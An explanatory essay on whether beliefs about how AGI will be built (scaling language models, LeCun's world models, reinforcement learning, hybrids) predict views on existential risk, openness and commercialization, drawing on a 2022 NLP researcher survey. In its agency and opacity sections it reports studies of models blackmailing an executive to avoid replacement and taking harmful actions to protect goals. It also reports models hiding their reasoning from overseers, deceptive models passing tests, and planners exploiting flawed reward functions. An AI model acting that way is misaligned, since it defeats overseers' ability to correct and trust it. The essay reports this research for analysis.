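# Do researchers' beliefs about the path to AGI predict their views on safety, openness and commercialization?

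## The competing views of how AGI will be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about which methods will work. Some expect AGI to come from making the language models behind today's chatbots larger and training them for longer. Others expect it to come from systems that learn how the physical world behaves, or from something nobody has invented yet. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI could destroy humanity, whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether laboratories should turn research into products. If the technical disagreement drives the other three, a researcher's view of how AGI will arrive should help predict their views on safety, openness and commercialization.

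Part of the technical disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI suggested AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's models.

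### Language models, scaling and reinforcement learning

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The standard measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

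Scaling means improving a model by giving known methods more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly with scale, while details such as network depth mattered little. With enough data and a model of the right size, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute would lower its loss to about 2.67 and raise that probability to about 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

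*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, in which L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. A power law without that floor therefore overstates the long-run gains. Believers in scaling are encouraged by how regular the gains are, and doubters by how much compute they require. But the curve predicts only the loss, while people argue about which abilities a model will have when it reaches a given loss.

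In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics, for example, a developer can have the model write many solutions, run each through an automatic checker and reinforce the ones that pass, without needing an answer written beforehand. The Decoder, a technology news site, names reinforcement learning as the method behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and, more recently, "reasoning" language models. The method is easiest to apply where results are easy to check, as with mathematical proofs, and harder to apply to work such as novels, which have no pass-or-fail test.

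### World models

A world model is a learned internal model of how an environment changes, which a system can use to predict and plan. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind runs a small model of reality to try out actions before taking them.

Its best-known advocate in AI is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. LeCun set out a full design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its core is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains in plain terms. Given two successive pieces of video, *x* and *y*, encoders turn each into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and a predictor estimates the summary of *y* from the summary of *x*. Because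 the predictor doesn't have to reproduce the pixels of *y*, the encoder can discard details that are both unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. An extra variable represents what *x* doesn't determine, such as whether another car will stop at the junction.

If the encoders gave every video the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless. Training therefore also pushes the summaries to carry as much information as possible, and limits how much the extra variable can carry. To plan, the system predicts the results of possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest penalty. Part of that penalty is hard-wired, so training cannot change it.

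Parts of the world-model design already work. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model could then handle objects with a robot arm that had contributed no training data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations and measures how the predictor improves with more parameters and data. Because this is scaling research on a world model, a person can reject language models as the path to AGI and still believe in scaling.

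*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no generally accepted definition of "world model". Researchers apply the term to planners that predict the effects of actions, and also to video generators that don't represent actions. They also disagree about whether world models should predict pixels. LeCun regards this as a waste of capacity. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), agrees that perfect pixels shouldn't be the goal, but argues that trying to reconstruct them is a good way to find out what a model's summary of its input has lost.

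Another dispute is whether language models already contain world models. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. On the other side, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when asked for a detour, as one would expect if it had learned the directions without learning the map.

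### Four beliefs about the path

The first belief is that scaling known methods is enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has held a version of it since 2017 and restated it in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He says clever new techniques matter much less than seven things: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the computation numerically stable. He counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives, so he sees adding reinforcement learning as part of the same scaling approach.

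The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that if these models learned the way people do, companies wouldn't have to build special practice environments to teach them to use spreadsheets and web browsers. He loosely attributed this argument to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow body of fiction, generalized poorly, while GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web, generalized much better. He expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as the number of tasks grows. He conceded that models need far more data than people do, but guessed that this won't matter. He was still unsure about tasks whose answers can't be checked, such as planning a mission to Mars.

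A second group thinks language models are the right base but need a few additions. The usual candidates are long-term planning, learning that continues after training ends, and a real understanding of the physical world, all of which The Decoder lists as weak points in its report on a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One argument for language as the base comes from Agüera y Arcas, who says that a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests and call on other programs where it is weak. This view is hard to separate from Amodei's because people can disagree about whether an addition such as lasting memory is a missing piece or just engineering.

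The third belief is that something else must replace language models, and it comes in two versions that are hard to reconcile. LeCun wants to replace them with world models. In a May 2025 interview quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, LeCun said that making language models bigger won't be enough to reach human-level AI: "This is just not going to happen." The technical reason, according to the slides of LeCun (2025), is that generating predictions works only for text and other data made of discrete units. The models of Kaplan and colleagues had 50,257 possible tokens, and a computer can give each of those a probability, but nobody can list every possibility for the next second of video.

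In the other version, AI learns mainly from experience. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect superhuman abilities from agents that learn mostly by acting and observing what happens. According to VentureBeat, they argue that progress from human data alone is slowing and that agents need data that improves as they do. This approach relies on reinforcement learning, which LeCun criticizes in his slides for needing "insane amounts of trials". Sutton is hard to place if researchers are sorted into two camps, because his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods with massive compute beat human ingenuity, and Amodei cites it as essentially the same hypothesis as his own.

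Finally, some researchers think AGI needs hybrid or symbolic methods. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and programs that a person can read, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic program that searches for short programs explaining a visual puzzle. It solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with a leading neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination beats either part alone. This result supports hybrids for one kind of puzzle under tight hardware limits, but it is weak evidence about what the largest systems need.

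### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The leading systems are language models that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning and often run as teams of agents, many copies that divide a task, use tools and check one another's work. These systems have solved famous problems, so the prediction that systems built on language models would stall before original research was wrong. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) defends the release against critics who said no mathematician had asked for them. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

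It is much less clear who was right, because people with each of the four beliefs can describe the same system in their own terms. For Amodei, a model that learns to prove theorems through reinforcement learning is an example of scaling. Someone who uses "scaling" to mean only more next-token prediction will count the reinforcement learning, the tools and the agent teams as additions to scaling. Silver and Sutton can point out that the model learned from its own attempts. Advocates of hybrids can point to Lean, a symbolic program that checks each step of a proof by fixed logical rules.

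In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote that the system in OpenAI's October release could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of the Lean proof assistant in a field where answers are checkable. More disclosure would help settle which it is, and Marcus complained that the release left out the procedure, the architecture and the failure rate.

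LeCun replies that mathematics and programming are unusually predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. He made this point in Seoul in October, according to IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, and added that fully self-driving cars still don't exist, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. Driving is a fair test to propose. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, says skeptics tend to name a new test each time AI passes the old one, and this complaint applies to any doubter who made an exception for mathematics only after the proofs appeared.

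Survey answers about scaling can therefore be ambiguous. A researcher who says that scaling current approaches won't produce AGI may want to make a small addition to language models or to abandon them, and may or may not count reinforcement learning as a current approach.

### Three stances, each with parts

A stance is a position on existential risk, openness or commercialization. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A researcher can worry a lot about existential risk and think that present harms, such as fraud, biased hiring software or false medical advice, are exaggerated, or the reverse, so a question about whether AI is "dangerous" mixes the two concerns.

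Openness covers methods, results and models. Open research means publishing how a system works, as Kaplan and colleagues did with their scaling laws while at OpenAI. Open weights means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can download and modify it. In its October release, OpenAI made the results public but kept the model and the method private. Openness also depends on the licence. Meta offered *V-JEPA* (2024) to researchers under terms that ruled out commercial use.

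Commercialization means turning research into products and letting revenue shape what a laboratory builds and releases. It is separate from racing, which is the effort to reach more powerful systems before rivals do. A laboratory funded by investors could race without selling anything. Amodei put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at 9 to 10 billion dollars, yet Fortune (2026) described the company's spending plans as more cautious than those of the biggest cloud companies. Amodei's reason was that a slight miscalculation could sink the company. This is a financial motive, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down for the sake of safety.

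### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that people who believe in scaling fear AGI, keep their models closed and sell access to them, while people who doubt scaling dismiss the danger and favour openness. The examples of Amodei and LeCun make this look plausible. Amodei warns about AI's dangers and runs a company that sells access to closed models. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

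Two famous opponents are too few to establish a correlation. The hypothesis combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. For example, believers in scaling might fear extinction more than doubters do but be no more inclined to keep model weights private. The hypothesis also predicts that believers will sell products but not whether doubters will, even though LeCun, a doubter, left Meta to build world models at a startup.

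## Why a belief about the path might imply a stance on safety or products

People can pick up a technical view and a political one from the same employer or friends. For the correlation to be rational, though, some argument has to lead from one to the other. For existential risk, the argument has to work through this sum:

P(catastrophe by a date) = Σ P(path leads to AGI by that date) × P(catastrophe given AGI by that path)

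The Σ means calculating the product for each path and adding the results. Each path counts only when it reaches AGI first, and the sum excludes disasters that don't require AGI. A belief about the path clearly affects a researcher's estimate of the chance of AGI, but its effect on their estimate of the danger once AGI exists is less obvious.

### Nearness

If known methods are enough, AGI requires only more compute, data and training, which companies can buy. Someone who thinks an essential idea is missing can't predict when AGI will arrive by extrapolating growth in those inputs. Believers in scaling should therefore expect AGI sooner, with less time to prepare for its dangers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei described a race between the growing power of models and slower progress in understanding how they work internally. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses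 in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts this with the forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

The inference from "scaling works" to "AGI is coming soon" is weaker than it looks. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues relates loss to compute, not to time. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there, and a person can accept the first kind and reject the second.

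Some researchers who doubt that language models will lead to AGI still expect it fairly soon. LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, though probably not from language models, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional skeptics now mostly forecast advanced AI within 3 to 20 years. Language models might even produce the missing idea themselves. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls this hope a rhetorical crutch and thinks superintelligence is many innovations away, if it is possible at all. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the hope harder to dismiss, though a proof is much easier to check than a theory of intelligence.

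Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to a later step in the argument. They think how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. That is a good reason to expect slow effects on jobs and growth, but it is less reassuring about an AI that breaks into computer systems, which needn't wait for any organization to adopt it. People who disagree about speed can also still agree about policy. Kapoor joined forecasters who expect much faster change to write *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which supports transparency from developers and independent audits.

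Finally, a person can worry without thinking AGI is near. The page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the website If Anyone Builds It claims no special knowledge of timing but urges action anyway, because forecasters have been wrong before. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Even Amodei, when an interviewer suggested that his urgency came from short timelines, answered that he wasn't sure and that timing is very hard to predict, according to the transcript on The Singju Post. He had just said that he gives warnings because the benefits could be so large that he feels obliged to point out what might spoil them.

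### Opacity

Anyone who expects AGI to be a much larger language model should expect it to be opaque. Programmers write each rule in ordinary software, whereas nobody chooses a neural network's parameters one by one. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers who don't know why a model behaves well can't rule out that it will behave badly in situations they haven't tested. Testing a model's behavior without examining its internals has limits, because a deceptive model would also behave well in the test.

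Researchers have made some progress in looking inside AI models. Amodei describes asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which activated an internal feature for "Texas", then one for "Austin". Anthropic had found more than 30 million such features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more. In 2025 he bet that within 5 to 10 years these methods would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

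Two leading teams have since become less ambitious. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who read that reasoning will miss more.

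But LeCun's design would be opaque too, because its encoders and predictor are trained neural networks, as language models are. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning would make his system much easier to interpret, provided that researchers can understand the hidden states of the world model. Understanding those states is most of the difficulty, though. A JEPA plans with lists of numbers, whereas a language model does at least some of its reasoning in words.

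The argument therefore separates people who expect AGI to be a neural network from people who expect a readable symbolic program, but it has little bearing on the disagreement between Amodei and LeCun. Not knowing how a model works also doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Amodei concedes that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the danger too, and he sympathizes both with people who find the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who find them laughable.

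### Agency

An agent chooses actions for their results, while a predictor, such as a weather model, only estimates what is true or what comes next. If prediction alone could produce AGI, the result might have no goals of its own and no reason to resist correction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. It argues that selection favours agents that preserve themselves, and that powerful agents of this kind compete with people. It doesn't claim the same safety for systems that imitate people, because people are agents.

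Bengio (2026) makes the case formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. His method prepares the training text to distinguish a claim about the world from the fact that somebody made it. The predictor then treats a sentence such as "I must not be switched off" as evidence about its writer, to explain rather than adopt. Training moves the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by combining the data with prior assumptions. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects, so it doesn't favour predictions that steer events.

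Today's chatbots don't meet these conditions, because developers train them on ordinary text and then reward them for results. Bengio also limits his claim to goals that arise inside the predictor, and somebody could still build the predictor into an agent.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, uses the same distinction to reach a conclusion that reverses the usual hypothesis. He expects language models to plateau and a "brain-like" AI, driven by reinforcement learning, to replace them, and he finds the replacement more frightening. *Foom & Doom 2* explains why, using made-up numbers for a model facing a difficult proof. Before training, the model has a 10^−50 chance of writing a correct proof. Next-token training raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. Imitation, the next-token stage,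 therefore multiplies the chance by 10^47, and the later training multiplies it by 300.

Byrnes concludes that language models get nearly all their competence, and ordinary human decency with it, by imitating people. A brain-like learner wouldn't imitate anyone by default. Watching a man queue for ice cream would teach it what queues are for but wouldn't make it want to queue, and watching people be kind wouldn't make it want to be kind. Its wants would come from a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that makes kindness an end in itself.

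Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* gives Byrnes's probability of doom as 90%. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he disagrees with most safety researchers because they expect language models to scale to superintelligence and he doesn't. His belief about the path does drive his stance on safety, but doubting language models makes him more afraid than the researchers who expect them to scale. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* also accepts that language models aren't secretly scheming, and concludes that they aren't the path to AGI, not that AGI will be safe.

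The mildness of language models may offer only limited reassurance. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) start from cases such as a test in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. They present models with the same conflict between achieving a goal and avoiding harm in several forms, from a forced choice to a simulated environment in which the model acts. Access to tools and incomplete information both changed how often the models chose the harmful action. A model that predicts what an agent would do next and has the tools to do it is, for practical purposes, an agent. Byrnes himself says that concern about language models should grow as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behaviour, and the leading systems of 2026 already depend on reinforcement learning.

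### Control by design

LeCun's optimism rests on a claim about architecture. The slides of LeCun (2024) call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and those for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, also titled *World Models*, show the mechanism. When the planner compares possible sequences of actions, the penalty it minimizes is

task cost(final state) + Σ guardrail cost(each predicted state)

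Suppose a robot is fetching coffee. A guardrail adds a large penalty to any plan in which its arm would hit someone, so the search rejects that plan before the arm moves. In LeCun's account, a language-model agent chooses an action without first predicting its effect. Fine-tuning can make bad actions rarer, but it doesn't add this check. Digital Watch reports that LeCun compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

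Safety then depends on what goes into the cost function. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points out that LeCun's 2022 paper covers this in a few phrases. LeCun suggests drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity, and each could give a capable planner a reason to seek power. For example, a robot that minimizes hunger is better off if nobody can refuse to recharge it.

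Adding a drive for kindness doesn't obviously help. Byrnes imagines people scoring video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network on the scores and freezing it inside the cost module. The robot could then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds with heroin drips, because they would be delighted and keep thanking it. The planner also searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find situations the frozen network misjudges. Hard-wiring the module keeps the robot's drives from drifting, but it would also make any mistake in them permanent.

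*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's design. It acknowledges that the result wouldn't be provably safe, but notes that neither is training language models on human feedback. The comparison is fair, but claiming that a design is no worse than the alternatives is much weaker than claiming that it is safe by design.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) works out when a guardrail could guarantee safety. It defines the safe set as all the states from which some policy can keep the system away from failure. A system that starts inside the set always has a safe action available, which the guardrail has to find. The AI makes decisions using its internal representation of the world, so the paper defines the safe set within that representation. The guardrail therefore can't prevent a harm that the representation leaves out.

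Experiments with predictive guardrails have had mixed results. *SafePred* (2026) made a computer-using agent safer by using language models to predict the consequences of its actions. However, weaker predictors often misclassified reasonable exploration as serious risk, and the guardrail was limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence didn't steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, agents could complete fewer tasks, and running costs rose substantially. Both papers tested guardrails around language-model agents, so they are evidence about predictive guardrails in general and only indirectly about LeCun's architecture.

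### Three imaginary researchers

The numbers below are invented. Each researcher takes only one path seriously, so the sum has a single term.

| Researcher | Chance that the path leads to AGI by the date | Chance of catastrophe given that AGI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in scaling | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| World-model optimist | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Doubter of language models who fears what replaces them | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

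The believer's risk estimate is 20 times the optimist's, as the hypothesis predicts. But the believer's higher probability of AGI by the date accounts for only a factor of two, and the other factor of ten comes from the optimist's confidence in guardrails. Even if the optimist were certain that AGI would arrive by the date, their risk estimate would be only 0.01. The fearful doubter gives AGI the same chance as the optimist, but their risk estimate is 50 times the optimist's and two and a half times the believer's. A doubter who gives AGI a 0.3 chance is more worried than this believer if they put the probability of danger given AGI above 0.2.

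If path belief affects only the chance of AGI, its correlation with total risk can be weak. Suppose three researchers give AGI a 0.6 chance and three give it 0.3. In each group, one puts the danger given AGI at 0.01, one at 0.1 and one at 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the believers an average total risk of 12.2%, twice the doubters' 6.1%. Yet the correlation between the chance of AGI and total risk is only about 0.29, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A weak correlation in a real survey would therefore be compatible with everyone reasoning well. The correlation would be stronger if most doubters trusted guardrails, and it could be negative if most doubters shared Byrnes's fears.

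### Openness

Someone who doubts that language models can become AGI can argue that publishing a model's weights brings nobody closer to a dangerous AGI and gives outside researchers something to study. That argument covers only existential risk. Newport doubts that scaling will suffice and dismisses the talk of extinction, but expects "more cyber mayhem" if the leading laboratories carry on as they are. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A doubter who takes hacking seriously could well want weights kept private.

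Belief in scaling can support either openness or secrecy about model weights. The argument for secrecy is that, if scaling leads to AGI, today's weights are an early version of it. Once they are published, nobody can recall them, and anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away. Publishing them would also help rivals catch up. Amodei hopes that democracies can "spend" part of a one- or two-year lead over China on making AI understandable, and a laboratory that published its best weights would give much of that lead away.

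A believer in scaling can argue for wide access on the grounds that, if AGI is coming soon, the worst outcome is for one company or government to control it alone. The question whose answer would change minds is whether AGI is more dangerous when many people control it or when only a few do, and a forecast about scaling doesn't answer that.

Someone with Byrnes's view might reasonably be comfortable with releasing the weights of language models but want to keep research on brain-like learning secret. A survey question about open weights would classify this person as supporting openness.

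### From scaling to sales

The commercial argument starts with the cost of the compute that scaling requires. If one training run cost $100 million, a run with ten times the compute would cost $1 billion and the next such step $10 billion, unless chips or methods became cheaper. Few universities or charities could pay for that, so a laboratory that believes in scaling needs investors. Investors want a return, so the laboratory has to sell products, and its customers then begin to influence what it builds.

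Each step can fail. Cheaper computing or better methods could hold costs down. A government or a parent company with profits from another business could pay. Investors might also wait years for a return if they think it will be large enough, which would let a laboratory spend heavily without selling anything.

The argument also gives no reason to expect doubters to stay out of business. World models learn from video, which contains a lot of data. In *World Models*, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes, slightly more than all the text used to train a typical large language model. He adds that people upload as many hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes as the child has spent awake. Training on much of that video would take a lot of compute, and therefore a lot of money. According to the same slides, AMI Labs' long-term aim is to become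 "the main provider of intelligent systems". In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble lists its intended markets as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

Doubt about scaling can be a reason to favour products. Newport thinks commercial discipline makes laboratories safer, and he wants them to make useful tools instead of chasing superintelligence, which he blames for their recklessness. His example is a hacking test in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He concedes that OpenAI's interest in going public may have added to the pressure for a good score, but thinks belief in superintelligence mattered more.

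### What the arguments predict

- If nearness is what matters, believers in scaling should give earlier dates for AGI and higher risks by a fixed date. Among people who expect AGI at the same time, path belief should make little difference to worry, and it should matter less when a question about risk has no deadline.
- Opacity should make people who expect a neural network more worried than people who expect a readable symbolic program. Advocates of language models and of learned world models should differ little.
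- On the agency argument, worry should rise with the role a person expects for reinforcement learning and goal-directed planning. People who think next-token prediction is nearly enough should be among the calmer ones, and some doubters of language models should be among the most afraid.
- Control by design should split the doubters. Those who trust built-in guardrails should give a low chance of catastrophe even when told to assume that AGI arrives, and those who think nobody can specify the guardrails should give a high one.
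- Doubters should be readier than believers to publish today's weights, except where they worry about hacking and other present misuse. Believers should divide over whether they fear wide access or concentrated power more.
- The need for capital should make path belief a better guide to how much money a laboratory raises than to whether it sells products. Laboratories that pursue world models should also turn to investors and customers once their training becomes expensive.

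## The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers

The most detailed published test of the hypothesis is a survey of researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes the survey, which ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The totals are therefore out of date, but because the same people answered questions about scaling, catastrophe, the release of systems, regulation and the influence of companies, the results show which of these views went together.

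### Who answered, and how

The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey. Among respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while China had 3% of respondents and 9% of members. More than three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP.

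The tilt toward Americans affects some of the totals. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. The researchers didn't reweight the answers, partly because the few respondents from Asia probably weren't typical of researchers there (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023, the peer-reviewed version). Correlations within the sample are less affected than totals, but they would also be misleading if views are correlated differently among people who ignored the survey.

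Respondents saw 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, and the instructions told people to pick a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly. They could also answer that they weren't informed enough, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to say. For every statement, fewer than 20% gave one of these answers. The percentages below exclude them and count weak agreement as agreement. Respondents also predicted what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing among five bands such as 20–40%.

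### What the questions measure

Eight of the statements bear most directly on the hypothesis.

| Subject | Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Scaling up established techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Path | The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Path | A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
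| Path | Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Existential risk | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Openness | It is unethical to build and publicly release a system that is easy to misuse | 59% | 57% |
| Regulation | Governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
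| Commercialization | Private firms have too much influence on the direction of the field | 77% | 61% |

(The 77% comes from the paper's chart. Its text gives 74%.)

None of these statements exactly measures a belief about the path to AGI or a stance on safety, openness or commercialization. The scaling statement is about NLP, and someone could expect scaling to solve every practical language problem without expecting it to produce AGI. Respondents also used their own definitions of AGI, because the survey team deliberately gave none. "Too much focus on scale" is a judgement about priorities, so someone could agree with it while believing that scaling works. The statement on release combines building a system with releasing it and doesn't mention model weights, so it arguably also covers a company that sells public access to a closed but easily misused model.

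The catastrophe statement caused the most trouble. It mentions neither AGI nor extinction, and comments showed that respondents had different events in mind. Some called the idea ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI the "big red button". Others thought a mistake by an AI serving as a minor warning indicator could cause a catastrophe during a tense standoff between nuclear powers. That scenario doesn't require AGI, and people who think language models are unreliable have more reason to fear it than people who are impressed by them. Still others said they would have agreed with the statement if it had used a milder comparison than nuclear war.

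The word "plausible" adds to the uncertainty. When one of the survey's authors summarized the results in an online post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a commenter pointed out that "plausible" might mean a chance of 1% or more to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. The author agreed and said that people who tested early drafts had pushed for wordings that seemed controversial. Little of this reached the public. In April 2023 the headline of Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, attributed the view to "a third of researchers".

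### Few believers in scaling, and many worried doubters

Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree that scaling would be enough, and 17% did. This was the survey's largest gap between prediction and result. Some respondents may have assumed that more people from industry were taking part, which would have made a higher guess reasonable. Even so, their average guesses about views on catastrophe and release were within two points of the results. They may have overestimated support for scaling because its enthusiasts were so prominent in public.

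Since 57% saw recent models as significant steps toward AGI and only 17% thought scaling would be enough even for NLP, at least 40% held the first view without the second. This figure is approximate because slightly different people declined to answer each question. Many of them probably thought that large models were a good base that still needed something added. Dividing respondents into believers and doubters would group them with people who considered language models a dead end.

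In the survey, 17% of researchers believed in scaling and 36% thought a catastrophe plausible. Even if everyone in the first group also belonged to the second, they would make up less than half of it, and the rest would be people who rejected the scaling statement. Most of the researchers who worried about catastrophe in 2022 therefore didn't believe that scaling was enough. Believers could still have been more likely than doubters to worry, but fear of AI wasn't confined to them.

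AI has changed a great deal since the survey, but the scaling question is still open. The 2023 version of the paper noted that the newest models had gained from both more training data and new techniques, so either side could cite them as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the sufficiency of scaling "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) found that even after ChatGPT's release, only 29% of 303 researchers in NLP and related fields considered current systems intelligent.

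### Which answers went together

Michael and colleagues tested for relations between answers using Spearman's rank correlation, which suits the survey because the answers have an order but no defined distance between them. "Agree" is stronger than "weakly agree", for example, but by no defined amount. The method replaces each answer with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match.

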